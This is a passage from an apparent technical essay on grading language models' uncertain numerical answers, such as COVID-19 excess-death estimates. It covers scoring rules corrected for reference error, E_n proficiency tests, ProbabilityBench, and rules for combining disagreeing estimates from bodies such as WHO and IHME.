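All of this assumes that the model's errors are independent of the reference's, which is doubtful for a language model that was probably trained on the reference. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ and both have a standard deviation of 1, the gap between them has a variance of 2(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, that variance is 1, the same as if the reference had no error, so coverage is 90% again. At higher correlations, the model looks better calibrated than it is, and a model that has memorized WHO's estimate will always "cover" it, however far the estimate is from the truth. A similar problem arises in laboratory comparisons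 when the organizers use the participants' average as the reference. ISO notes that the usual scores then understate each laboratory's deviation, because its own result has pulled the average towards it.

### Correcting the score

The interval score and the CRPS are proper only with respect to the value the evaluator uses as truth. Ferro (2017) points out in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* that if this value contains errors, proper scoring rules favour good forecasts of the observation over good forecasts of the truth. They can therefore rank a worse forecaster first. Scores also change with the quality of the observations, so if a benchmark replaced its references with better ones, every model's score might improve even though no model had improved.

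Ferro's solution is to change the scoring rule so that its average over possible reference errors equals the score that the forecast would have received against the truth. The logarithmic score is the simplest case. For a bell-curve forecast with centre μ and standard deviation σ, and a reference value y, it is

log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log 2π,

where lower is better. If the reference error has a variance of ω², the squared distance (y − μ)² is too large by ω² on average. The corrected score, which Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, write out for this case, simply subtracts the excess:

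log σ + ((y − μ)² − ω²) / (2σ²) + ½ log 2π.

The table shows both versions for the earlier example, where the model's justified belief and the reference error each have a standard deviation of 1. It leaves out the constant ½ log 2π.

| Standard deviation that the model reports | Expected score, uncorrected | Expected score, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.31 | 1.31 |
| 1 (honest) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
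| 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The model scores best by honestly reporting its own uncertainty only if the correction is applied. Otherwise, it scores best by reporting 1.41, the standard deviation of the gap between its estimate and the reference.

The correction works only on average, so single scores can be misleading. If a model reports a standard deviation of 0.1 and the reference happens to match its central estimate exactly, its corrected score is about −52, against −0.5 for the honest report. Over many questions, the overconfident model would average about +48, which is far worse. But as with the interval score, it could do well by chance on a small benchmark.

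Bessac and Naveau's alternative is less erratic. Instead of scoring the forecast against the reference, they work out which true values are plausible given that reference and average the ordinary score over them. In the bell-curve case, this replaces y with a compromise between the reference and the typical true value:

ȳ = (ω²μ₀ + σ₀²y) / (σ₀² + ω²),

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of true values in general. The squared distance becomes (ȳ − μ)² plus the variance that remains in the truth once the reference is known, which is ω²σ₀² / (σ₀² + ω²). Naveau and Bessac prove that these scores never vary more than Ferro's and have the same mean.

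Bessac and Naveau also tested the method in simulations, where they knew the truth. They checked how well a statistical test based on 1,000 data points could tell a flawed forecast from a perfect one. With uncorrected scores, the test rejected even the perfect forecast too often, and more so as the noise increased. It did about as well with the corrected scores as it would have with the truth. They then applied the method to a month of hourly wind speeds from one station in Wisconsin. They took an error variance of 0.25 from earlier research, which was about a sixth of the variance of the wind speeds. The corrected scores varied much less than the uncorrected ones, and their averages were closer to the ideal.

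This method requires the evaluator to know how the true values are distributed, as well as how large the reference error is. A weather station has years of records from which to estimate that distribution, but there is no comparable record for the death toll of a pandemic. A wrong assumption about the distribution would also reward models for answers that differ from their best estimates. Suppose the evaluator assumes that true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the reference error also has a standard deviation of 1, and a model has strong evidence that the true value is 2. The reference will be about 2 on average, but the formula will replace it with 1, so the model can expect a better score for an answer centred on 1 than for one centred on 2. Ferro's correction avoids this problem because it uses only the distribution of the error. It is therefore safer for quantities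 like excess deaths, even though its scores are noisier.

### An adjustment that counts the error twice

The ordinary CRPS compares the forecast with a step at the reference value. When the reference is uncertain, it seems natural to replace the step with a smooth curve that represents the error. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir proposed this in 2012. If F is the forecast and G is the distribution of the error, their score is

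S = ∫ (F(x) − G(x − y))² dx.

Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) prove in *Properization* that this rule is not proper. At each x, the expected squared difference is smallest when F(x) equals the average of G(x − y) over the reference values y that the forecaster considers possible. That average is the distribution of the reference with a second error added, so the rule makes forecasters count the error twice. In the example above, the best-scoring report has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73, compared with 1.41 under the unadjusted CRPS, so the adjustment makes the problem worse.

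They instead add the error to the forecast and then use the ordinary CRPS. If the reference error has a standard deviation of 1, a model that reports a standard deviation of 1 is graded as if it had reported 1.41. That matches the spread of the reference around the model's central estimate, so a model again gets its best expected score by reporting its actual uncertainty. This is easy to do and doesn't require the distribution of true values, but scores still depend on the quality of the reference. A perfect forecast with a standard deviation of 1 has an expected CRPS of 0.56 against the truth and 0.80 against a reference with an error of the same size. The rule can therefore be used to compare models on the same questions, but not to compare a model's scores on, say, Peru and India.

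### What the evaluator has to know about the error

Brehmer and Gneiting's correction assumes that the reference equals the truth plus an independent error with a known distribution. Ferro's method also requires the distribution of the reference for any given true value. Engineers can estimate this distribution for an anemometer by comparing instruments, but the only readily available description of the error in WHO's estimate is WHO's own interval.

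Overestimating and underestimating the reference's error both distort the score. Suppose the evaluator assumes an error variance of 1 when it is really 0.25. The corrected logarithmic score then subtracts too much, and a model whose own estimate of the standard deviation is 1 gets its best expected score by reporting 0.5. So an evaluator who overstates the reference's uncertainty, perhaps out of caution, rewards the overprecision that the benchmark was meant to detect. If the assumed error is too small, the rule rewards vagueness, though less than an uncorrected rule would.

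Published intervals also leave out some errors. WHO's first interval for Germany did not contain its corrected estimate, so an adjustment based on that interval would have been much too small. Because WHO used one model for all countries without death counts, its errors for those countries probably have common causes and won't average out over a benchmark that covers 50 of them.

The corrections don't help much when reference bodies contradict each other. In the third view's example, the honest interval of 13.4 to 16.6 million had an interval score of 35.2 against IHME's central estimate. If the grader first widens the interval to roughly 13.1 to 16.9 million to allow for IHME's stated uncertainty, the score improves only to about 30. Ramon warns of a similar problem in seasonal wind forecasting, where the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of observational reference.

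### The E_n number

Laboratories use a simpler method. In a proficiency test, an organizer sends samples of the same material to many laboratories and compares their results with an assigned value, which plays the role of the reference answer. One common measure is the E_n number, which ISO defines as

E_n = (x − X) / √(U(x)² + U(X)²),

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value and U is the *expanded uncertainty* of each. This is usually twice the standard deviation, so that the range from x − U(x) to x + U(x) has a confidence level of about 95%.

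According to *Evaluating Inter-Laboratory Comparison Data* (Frahm and Wright, 2022), the most common criterion passes a result if E_n is between −1 and 1 inclusive. The table shows four answers to a question whose reference is 100 with an expanded uncertainty of 8.

| Answer | Calculation | E_n | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 ± 6 | 10 / √(36 + 64) | 1.0 | Borderline pass |
| 110, no uncertainty | 10 / √(0 + 64) | 1.25 | Fail |
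| 110 ± 40 | 10 / √(1,600 + 64) | 0.25 | Pass |
| 105, no uncertainty | 5 / √(0 + 64) | 0.63 | Pass |

Guides differ on how to treat an E_n value of exactly 1.0. ISO treats it as a possible reason to review the result, and Eurachem's leaflet for laboratories, *Understanding PT performance assessment*, also requires a value below 1. The current edition of the standard, ISO (2022), still has a section on E_n.

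An answer with no stated uncertainty passes the E_n test if it lies within U(X) of the reference value. If the published interval is symmetrical, this means the answer must fall inside it. The test avoids the main weakness of SimpleQA Verified's tolerances, which is that they depend on the size of the number rather than its uncertainty. But an unqualified "15 million" would easily pass against WHO's global estimate, with an E_n of 0.1, so this test doesn't require answers to mention uncertainty either.

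### Vague answers pass

The answer "110 ± 40" has the same central value as "110 ± 6" but a much lower E_n, only because its stated uncertainty is larger. A model can always improve its E_n by stating more uncertainty, so E_n is not suitable for training or ranking models. The Economist's estimate of excess deaths passes against WHO's with an E_n of about 0.7, while IHME's fails with 1.6, although their central estimates are almost the same. An estimate of "0 to 60 million" would also pass, with an E_n of 0.5.

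In metrology, Frahm and Wright note that unstable measurements make it easier for a laboratory to pass, and that it is easier for every laboratory to pass with a poor transfer standard, the device they circulate to compare their measurements. They found this problem in past comparisons of flow, temperature and pressure. They favour newer criteria that allow a verdict of "inconclusive". When they applied these criteria to recent comparisons, most verdicts stayed the same, but some passes became inconclusive. A benchmark could use the same verdict for questions whose references are too uncertain to separate good answers from bad ones.

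Organizers also combine E_n with other checks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Chemical Proficiency Testing Statistical Manual* (2024) assesses laboratories by both E_n and the z-score, which divides the deviation from the assigned value by a target standard deviation that the organizer chooses. A z-score from −2 to 2 is acceptable, and one of 3 or more in either direction is not. If the assigned value is 100 and the target standard deviation is 10, "140 ± 60" passes on E_n but fails with a z-score of 4. The z-score therefore catches inaccurate answers that pass E_n only because their intervals are wide, but an answer with a wide interval still passes both tests if its central value is close enough to the assigned value, as "110 ± 40" does.

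To catch that answer, an organizer has to check the stated uncertainty itself. ISO suggests flagging a standard uncertainty of more than 1.5 times the spread of the participants' results. If that spread is 10, the limit is 15, so "110 ± 40", which has a standard uncertainty of 20, is flagged. ISO also suggests flagging a standard uncertainty below that of the reference, because a participant is unlikely to know the value better than the reference laboratory does. It describes both limits as informative only, since an unusual uncertainty can still be valid.

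An evaluator could apply the same limits to language models, treating each model as a participant. The lower limit seems useful, because a model that gives a narrower interval for the pandemic's toll than WHO does probably has no basis for that precision. The upper limit is riskier. If most models repeat the same famous number, the spread of their answers will be small, and the limit will flag the one model whose wide interval reflects the real uncertainty. A proper scoring rule corrected for reference error penalizes vagueness better, and E_n can serve as a quick check of whether an answer and a reference are compatible.

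### ProbabilityBench: worlds with known probabilities

The Australian manual allows organizers of proficiency tests to use the participants' consensus as the assigned value when nothing else is practical, but warns that a consensus isn't traceable to any external reference. In its example, 21 laboratories measured the share of methamphetamine in a sample, and their results ranged from 45.9% to 100%. The consensus was 57.4%, with an expanded uncertainty of only 1.4 points. That uncertainty shrinks as more laboratories take part, even if they all make the same mistake. A better option is to mix a known amount of the substance into a clean sample, so that the organizer already knows the answer.

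*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for probabilities. The benchmark, released in October, consists of simulated worlds. The researchers wrote the rules of these worlds, so they can calculate the correct probability for every question. In one world, a model reads a short memo about a scientific paper and estimates the probability that a journal or conference will accept it.

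Each paper has eight qualities, such as novelty, technical validity and clarity, each with three levels. The simulation combines them into a score, using weights that depend on the type of paper, and adds a hidden random adjustment between −5 and 5. The adjustment has a 72% chance of being zero, a 14% chance of being positive and a 14% chance of being negative. The paper is accepted if the total reaches 11.5, unless it has a serious flaw in validity. To find the correct answer for a memo, Dai and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the hidden states that fit the memo and lead to acceptance, then divide by the total probability of all the states that fit it. One sample memo describes a sound theoretical paper of narrow interest, and its exact probability of acceptance is 0.860. A paper just above the threshold has the same probability, because it is accepted unless the adjustment is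 negative.

The researchers make the task more uncertain by leaving information out of the memo. When the memo covers all eight qualities, the best possible predictor is wrong on 3.4% of the papers. Leaving out novelty raises this error rate to 9.1%, and leaving out technical validity as well raises it to 10.9%.

They grade a model's probability q against the exact probability p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

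p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero only if q equals p. For the sample memo, a model that answers 0.95 gets 0.06. An ordinary benchmark would know only whether the paper was accepted, and 86% of the time it would score the overconfident 0.95 above the correct 0.86.

Dai and colleagues compared 16 models, half of them "decision models" that return a probability directly instead of writing text. With 25 example memos and their outcomes in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra was closest to the exact probabilities for peer review. In a separate test without novelty in the memos, they varied the number of examples. Going from none to 50 improved the average divergence of a decision model called Jev from 0.248 to 0.203, but worsened that of GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411. Luna's result with 50 examples is worse than the roughly 0.36 that the published figures imply for a model that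 always answered 24.1%, the overall acceptance rate.

Known probabilities can also be used to test measures of calibration. The researchers gave the exact probabilities to a standard estimator of calibration error, which checks many subgroups of papers and reports the largest discrepancy. The true error was zero, but the estimate was positive at every sample size they tried. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore look miscalibrated because the test has too few questions, even when the reference has no error.

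Tests like this can show whether a model turns incomplete evidence into reasonable probabilities, and whether a grading method scores a correct answer as correct. They show less about how the model would answer a question about excess deaths. The memos follow fixed templates, every outcome is yes or no, and the model learns from examples from one consistent world. It never has to choose between two respected sources or decide whether a published interval is too narrow.

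The exact probabilities also exist only because somebody wrote the rules. Researchers could simulate a pandemic in the same way, hide the death records of half the countries, have several simulated agencies estimate the toll, and check which grading rule ranks the estimates correctly. That would be a good test of the corrections described above, but it would not reveal the size of WHO's or IHME's real errors, which the corrections depend on.

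## Building one reference from bodies that disagree

All four views need a reference to grade against, and when reference bodies disagree, someone has to build one from several estimates. The containment and overlap rules need a range, the interval score needs a single value, and the corrections from measurement science need a value with a standard deviation. For excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, the method used to combine the estimates can determine whether a grader accepts 14.9 million, 18.2 million, both or neither.

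### Six rules applied to two estimates

The simplest rule is to use one body's estimates. If an evaluator stores only WHO's range, the reference has one definition and one method, and its country figures add up to its world total. Figures combined from several bodies generally don't. But the benchmark then includes any mistakes that body made and counts every other body's estimate as wrong.

The *hull* runs from the lowest to the highest bound that any accepted body gives, here 13.3 to 19.6 million. It includes 16.8 million, which lies in the gap between the two intervals. Including that value seems acceptable, since each body may be wrong in a different direction.

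The *intersection* contains only the values that every body considers plausible. Here it is empty, because WHO's interval ends at 16.6 million and IHME's begins at 17.1 million. A non-empty intersection can be worse, because it can look very precise when the bodies barely agree. If WHO's upper bound had been 17.2 million, the intersection would have been 17.1 to 17.2 million.

Another option is to average the central estimates. The usual method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. If body i reports xᵢ with a standard deviation of sᵢ, the weights are wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², and the average is

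x̄ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with a standard deviation of 1/√(Σ wᵢ).

A bell curve's 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide. WHO's interval is 3.3 million wide and IHME's is 2.5 million, which imply standard deviations of 0.84 million and 0.64 million. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives IHME 64% of the weight. The weighted average is 17.0 million, with a standard deviation of 0.51 million.

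*Pooling* combines the whole distributions instead of their centres. An equal-weight pool treats the two bodies as equally likely to be right, so half of its probability comes from WHO's bell curve and half from IHME's. An evaluator can also keep the estimates separate and either accept an answer that matches one of them or require an answer that reports both.

| Rule | Centre (millions) | 95% or accepted range (millions) | Central figures inside |
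|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to WHO | 14.9 | 13.3–16.6 | WHO's |
| Defer to IHME | 18.2 | 17.1–19.6 | IHME's |
| Hull | none | 13.3–19.6 | both |
| Intersection | none | empty | neither |
| Average, equal weights | 16.6 | 15.5–17.6 | neither |
| Average, inverse-variance weights | 17.0 | 16.0–18.0 | neither |
| Pool, equal weights | 16.6 | 13.5–19.2 | both |
| Separate | 14.9 and 18.2 | 13.3–16.6 or 17.1–19.6 | both |

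A benchmark that stored the inverse-variance range, 16.0 to 18.0 million, would mark both headline estimates wrong. The formula assumes that the bodies measured the same number with independent errors of the size they state, so a second estimate always makes the result more precise, however far apart the two are. That assumption is hard to believe here, because two such estimates would differ by 3.3 million or more only about 0.2% of the time. The equal-weight pool puts 24% of its probability in the inverse-variance range.

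Inverse-variance weighting also gives too much weight to bodies that understate their uncertainty. If IHME had published an interval half as wide, its share of the weight would have risen from 64% to 87%. This is worrying here because the WHO team criticizes IHME's intervals for being too narrow.

A pooled range is less sensitive to the choice of weights than an average of the central estimates. An evaluator who trusted WHO three times as much as IHME would get a pooled range of 13.4 to 19.0 million, close to the equal-weight range. The same weights would move the average from 16.6 to 15.7 million. So evaluators who find both bodies credible but disagree on how much to trust each can still agree on a range.

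A pool also works with the interval score. The evaluator can score a model's answer against values drawn from each body's distribution and average the results. At 90% confidence, the best answer is then the pool's 5th to 95th percentiles, 13.8 to 19.0 million. A model whose answer reflected both estimates would do well, while one that repeated a single body's interval would take a large penalty about half the time.

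### When results differ by more than their stated errors

Physicists often have to combine measurements that are too far apart for their stated errors. A common remedy, which the physicist Raymond Birge proposed in 1932, is to keep the inverse-variance average and widen its uncertainty. The *Birge ratio* for N results is

R = √(Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (N − 1)).

If the stated errors are right, R should be around 1. For WHO and IHME, the sum is 9.8 and N − 1 is 1, so R is about 3.1. Multiplying the standard deviation of 0.51 million by R gives 1.59 million, which widens the 95% range to 13.9 to 20.1 million, and this range now includes both headline figures.

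The Particle Data Group, which publishes the standard tables of particle properties, uses the same ratio and calls it the *scale factor*. The group reasons that when results scatter too much, at least one experiment has probably underestimated its error. Since nobody knows which one, it enlarges all the errors by the same factor. If the ratio is below 1, the group leaves the uncertainty alone. If the ratio is very large, the group may refuse to average the results. A ratio of 3.1 from only two results might well justify refusing.

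The group also leaves very imprecise results out of the calculation of the ratio, because an estimate compatible with a wide range of values can make the combination look more certain. For example, *The Economist*'s estimate is 18.0 million, with an interval of 12.9 to 21.0 million. Adding it as a third bell curve barely moves the average, but it raises N − 1 from 1 to 2, which lowers the ratio from 3.1 to 2.2 and shrinks the combined range to 14.9 to 19.2 million. The group excludes results whose error is more than 3√N times that of the average. *The Economist*'s error is just under that limit, so its estimate would still be included.

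Laboratories' values for the gravitational constant, for example, differ by up to about 0.05%, although several laboratories state errors below 0.003%. CODATA, the committee that sets the accepted values of physical constants, multiplied the stated errors of 16 measurements by 3.9 for its 2018 recommendation. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) points out that applying a common factor widens the uncertainty of the recommended value without changing the value itself. The paper also includes a forecast that this uncertainty is unlikely to shrink in the foreseeable future, because the Birge ratio falls only slowly as new measurements accumulate.

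The Birge method's main weakness is that it keeps the weights fixed. *Atomic clock frequency ratios with fractional uncertainty ≤ 3.2 × 10^-18* (2025) warns that the method can bias the average when the scatter is large compared with the individual errors, as it was in that paper's comparison of ytterbium and strontium clocks. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024) says that the original method lacks statistical foundations, though its simplicity helps explain why it is still so common.

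Medical researchers generally prefer a *random-effects model*. It assumes that each source has its own hidden error on top of the one it reports, and that these hidden errors have a variance of τ². Metrologists call τ the *dark uncertainty*. Each weight becomes 1/(sᵢ² + τ²), and one common method chooses τ so that the scatter is exactly as large as expected:

Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (sᵢ² + τ²) = N − 1.

For the two excess-death estimates, τ is 2.2 million, far larger than either stated standard deviation. The weights are therefore almost equal, at 49% for WHO and 51% for IHME, and IHME no longer dominates because of its narrower interval. The average falls to 16.6 million, with a 95% range of 13.4 to 19.8 million.

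*Bayesian model selection* (2021) compares the random-effects and Birge approaches in simulations. Random effects still estimated the overall mean well when the data followed the Birge assumption, but the Birge approach could give unreliable results when the data followed the random-effects assumption. This is a good reason to prefer random effects when the evaluator doesn't know which assumption holds.

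Neither method works well with only two sources, though. Both ranges above use 1.96 standard deviations, which treats the scatter as known, but two numbers are a poor basis for estimating how widely competent bodies differ. The textbook correction for such a small sample replaces 1.96 with 12.7, which widens the random-effects range to between −4 million and 38 million. That range is useless as a reference because existing knowledge of the pandemic already narrows it further, but it shows that the more sensible-looking ranges depend on the 1.96 as well as the evidence.

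### Agreement is weaker evidence when bodies share data

The formulas so far treat each body as an independent witness. Suppose n bodies make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. Averaging them reduces the variance only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent bodies would. With five bodies and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7. However many more bodies join in, it never reaches 2.

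Reference bodies for excess deaths use many of the same national death counts, and where there are none, they predict from similar information, such as reported COVID-19 deaths. Some sources that seem separate report the same estimate. The United Nations explains that WHO and the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs jointly convened the expert group behind WHO's figures, so a UN web page that gives 14.9 million is not a second estimate.

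Shared data also makes disagreement harder to explain. If the errors in the WHO and IHME estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the estimates should be closer together than if their errors were independent, and the equivalent of the Birge ratio would rise from 3.1 to 4.3.

No rule in this section can detect an error that all the bodies share. In 2022, WHO's first interval for Germany was 161,000 to 229,000 and IHME's was 193,000 to 210,000. The Birge ratio for this pair is 0.45, so the estimated dark uncertainty is zero. Yet WHO's corrected estimate, 122,000, is 39,000 below even the hull. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), which applies a random-effects model to measurements from semiconductor manufacturing, notes that the estimated dark uncertainty is in general only a lower bound on the missing uncertainty, because the results may share errors.

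### Which sources to count: migrant deaths in the Mediterranean

Excluding a source can matter as much as weighting it. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) examines how four kinds of source report deadly incidents at sea. The analysis starts from the Missing Migrants Project, a database run by the UN's International Organization for Migration that lists the sources for each incident. From 2014 to 2025, the database recorded 1,562 incidents and 25,712 people dead or missing on the Central Mediterranean route.

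| Kind of source | Share of recorded incidents it reported |
|---|---|
| UN and other intergovernmental bodies | 72% |
| Media | 30% |
| NGOs and humanitarian groups | 17% |
| Governments and coast guards | 11% |

On this route, governments reported about one in nine recorded incidents, yet an evaluator who ranked sources by authority, as DeepWeb-Bench does, might well put them first. The ranking would also have to change over time. In 2014 and 2015, the media were the strongest source and the UN bodies contributed little, partly because of how the database team worked in those years.

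Researchers can use the overlap between lists to estimate how many incidents all of them missed. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur and two lists each record 500 of them. If the lists are independent, about 250 incidents will be on both, and a researcher can estimate the total from the lists alone as 500 × 500 / 250 = 1,000. But if journalists copy from press releases, the overlap might be 400, and the same calculation would give only 625, making the lists look more complete than they are.

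Zens and Sigman therefore used a model that sorts incidents into hidden classes, each with its own reporting rates and typical death toll. The model allows for some dependence between lists and for large shipwrecks being more likely to be reported than small ones. Its median estimate is 35,521 deaths, with a 95% credible interval of 31,922 to 41,413. A simpler model that assumed independent lists mostly gave results in the lower part of that interval, as the copying example would suggest.

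The recorded total of 25,712 is a minimum, so it would be a mistake to combine it with the modelled estimates in a single range. A benchmark that accepted only answers within 5% of it would reject every value in the credible interval. Even the modelled estimate may be too low, because when sources disagree about the toll of a shipwreck, the database keeps only the most conservative verified number. The database may also omit some of the sources that reported an incident, which would affect the estimated death toll less predictably.

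The results depend somewhat on how the researchers grouped the sources. Splitting government sources into European and non-European ones, with the data divided by year and season, raised the interval to 34,060–45,075, although some combinations of sources then had only one or two incidents. Most of the other groupings and time divisions gave ranges close to the main interval. An evaluator could store the main interval and note the higher one, which is more informative than a single range covering every specification the researchers tried.

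### Outliers and official objections

A single careless estimate can widen the hull without limit. If a third body published "5 to 60 million" for the world's excess deaths, the hull would become 5 to 60 million, and a containment rule would accept almost any answer. With three or more bodies, it is safer to take the median of the lower bounds and the median of the upper bounds. Adding either *The Economist*'s interval or "5 to 60 million" to those of WHO and IHME then gives 13.3 to 19.6 million. But medians don't protect against a fault that several bodies share, and they don't help with only two bodies, because the median of two bounds is their average.

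Evaluators can also exclude bad estimates before combining the rest. They need criteria that don't depend on whether the result is convenient, such as a published method, a defined quantity and an interval tested on data the model hadn't seen. IHME's 2022 global estimate would probably meet these criteria despite the errors critics found for individual countries, so evaluators would still need to use judgement.

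Official status alone is a poor reason to include an estimate. India reported 481,000 COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021, while WHO estimated 4.74 million excess deaths. According to the South China Morning Post, WHO added a disclaimer, under pressure from New Delhi, that its figure was not the Indian government's official estimate. Including the government's figure would lower the bottom of India's accepted range from 3.31 million to 0.48 million. That figure counts reported deaths, not excess deaths, so a benchmark that asks for the government's position should store it under a separate question.

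### How a stored range goes stale

IHME's 2024 revision, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*, substantially lowered its estimate to about 15.9 million excess deaths, with 5.89 million in 2020 and 9.97 million in 2021. Adding the bounds for the two years gives a range of roughly 14.7 to 17.3 million, which assumes that the errors in both years go in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be about 14.9 to 16.8 million.

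WHO has also revised its estimates. Its *World health statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths at 10.4 million in 2021 and 22.1 million from 2020 to 2023. For 2020, it reports that deaths were 6.2% above the expected level. Msemburi and colleagues had estimated 7.97%, or 4.47 million deaths, which implies about 56 million expected deaths that year. If the expected number has changed little, 6.2% is about 3.5 million deaths, and the new total for 2020 and 2021 is close to 14 million.

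| Estimate (millions) | 2020 | 2021 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHME, 2022 | – | – | 18.2 (17.1–19.6) |
| WHO, December 2022 | 4.47 (3.91–5.07) | 10.36 (9.06–11.97) | 14.83 (13.23–16.58) |
| IHME, 2024 | 5.89 (5.48–6.44) | 9.97 (9.26–10.9) | about 15.9 |
| WHO, 2026 | about 3.5 | 10.4 (9.6–11.1) | about 14 |

The gap between the two bodies' totals has narrowed from more than 3 million to about 2 million. IHME's new total is inside WHO's 2022 interval and more than a million below the bottom of IHME's own 2022 interval. IHME may have changed its estimates partly in response to criticism, since its new estimate for Japan, the main case that Schöley and colleagues raised against it, is negative.

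WHO and IHME also disagree about timing, which the totals don't show. Their latest figures nearly match for 2021, but IHME's figure for 2020 is about two-thirds higher than WHO's. A benchmark could therefore have a fairly narrow range for the two years together but need a very wide one for 2020 alone.

These revisions affect each stored reference differently. An evaluator who deferred to IHME in 2022 would now reject IHME's latest figure. The inverse-variance range, 16.0 to 18.0 million, excludes the latest central estimates of both bodies. The 2022 hull contains both estimates, but it also accepts 18.2 million, which neither WHO nor IHME now supports. Under DeepWeb-Bench's overlap rule, an agent that reported 14.7 to 17.3 million from IHME's revision would cover 41% of the old hull and get half marks.

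Checking the original web page may not reveal a revision. WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with COVID-19 (modelled estimates)* (2021), the dataset's download page, lists its latest update as 19 May 2023 and covers only 2020 and 2021. A program that collects references from that page would miss the 2026 figures.

Automatic updates can also pick up the wrong quantity. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, from the next round of the study behind IHME's 2024 revision, estimates deaths from COVID-19 itself. Its figures for 2020 and 2021 add up to 14.9 million, the same as WHO's original headline figure for excess deaths. Its total for 2020 to 2023 is 18.0 million, close to IHME's old estimate of excess deaths for two years. Both matches are coincidences, but a search agent that compared only the numbers would treat them as confirmation.

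Revisions happen even where death records are good. *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) raised its estimate for 2020 to 2023 from 0.7% to 2.0% above expected deaths (95% interval 0.5% to 3.3%), because new, smaller official population estimates lowered the number of expected deaths. The new interval still contains the old central estimate, but a relative tolerance of 5% around the old estimate would exclude the new one by a wide margin.

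Evaluators should store each body's estimate separately, with its date and definition, and calculate the combined range from those records. When a body revises its figure, they can replace one entry and regrade old answers without asking the models again. They also need to keep the earlier version, because otherwise a model's score may change from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to the model.

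### Testing the rules against better counts

The best evidence for a combining rule would be its record on questions that were later settled. Researchers would take the estimates that several bodies published when data were scarce, combine them by each rule, and check how often each rule's range contained the value a better count later established. They could grade the ranges with the interval score, which penalizes width as well as misses, so that a hull wouldn't score best just because it is wide.

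A limited search found no study that runs this comparison on official estimates. The simulations in *Bayesian model selection* use artificial data. Zens and Sigman also tested their model on artificial data, and its 95% intervals for the number of unrecorded deaths contained the true number 93.5% of the time on average. Neither test shows how often real agencies share an error.

IHME's and WHO's later estimates of excess deaths are a weak substitute. They slightly favour the wider ranges over the inverse-variance range. But this is a single case, the later estimates are still modelled, and they may have moved closer together partly because each body had read the other's work.

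Total deaths would make a better test than excess deaths, because a country can eventually count them. If the WHO and IHME teams published the predictions and intervals from their leave-one-out tests for the same places, anyone could combine them by each rule and compare the results with the real counts. With 50 countries and coverage near 90%, the coverage estimate would be accurate to within about 8 percentage points, or less accurate if the countries' errors are correlated. That is enough to reject a rule that fails badly, but probably not to choose between a pool and a random-effects model.

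If the hull missed the true count much more than 5% of the time, the likely explanation would be errors the bodies share, and evaluators would need to extend their ranges beyond every published bound.

In one such case from physics, Birge reviewed the measurements of the speed of light in 1941 and recommended 299,776 km/s, with an uncertainty of 4 km/s. The then-recent measurements agreed closely, so his own ratio gave no reason to widen the range. In 1983, after far better measurements, physicists defined the speed as 299,792.458 km/s, which differs from Birge's value by about four times his stated uncertainty.

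## Is a needlessly exact answer an error?

The title of WHO's May 2022 report gives a single number, 14.9 million, and the range appears only in the text. A model that answers with the same number passes under a containment rule but scores zero under DeepWeb-Bench's overlap rule, so a benchmark's designers have to decide whether giving only one number is an error.

Those who accept the answer argue that a number inside the credible range is right, and that its precision is a matter of style. In ordinary speech, a number is usually a best guess. Someone who says a drive takes four hours isn't claiming to know the time to the minute. The user can also ask about the uncertainty if it matters.

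Those who reject it agree with the second view that a bare number can mislead people even when it is right. Everybody knows that drive times vary, but a reader may well take "14.9 million" to be accurate to within about 100,000. On this view, the model's answer also falsely implies that the toll is known that precisely.

### What people want from an estimate

Psychologists have studied this conflict in people. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had participants rank estimates in order of preference. They describe a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, because a coarse estimate is more likely to be right but gives the listener less information.

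*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one comparison in which participants saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Participants learned that the true number was 159. About 90% said "140 to 150" was better, although only "50 to 300" contained the answer.

This supports the idea that people will forgive a small error in exchange for a useful answer. But the participants compared two ranges, not a range and a single number. They also knew the correct answer, so they could see that the narrow range missed it by only nine countries. Someone who asks about excess deaths can't see how far off an answer is.

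In the 1997 paper's study of how people produce estimates, three groups of about 44 people answered the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group chose how coarse to make their answers, as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. The second gave 95% confidence intervals, and the third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error. The ranges contained the truth 55%, 43% and 45% of the time respectively, and their typical widths did not differ significantly. Asking for near-certainty made little difference to people's ranges or to GPT-4o-mini's intervals.

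Yaniv and Foster suggest that people use the width of a range to signal how large an error to expect, not to mark limits that almost certainly contain the truth. People's wider ranges did tend to have larger errors, with an average within-person correlation (on logarithmic scales) between 0.71 and 0.82 in each of the three groups. To contain the truth 95% of the time, the median participant in the confidence-interval group would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. For example, an estimate of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States would become −280 to 740 million.

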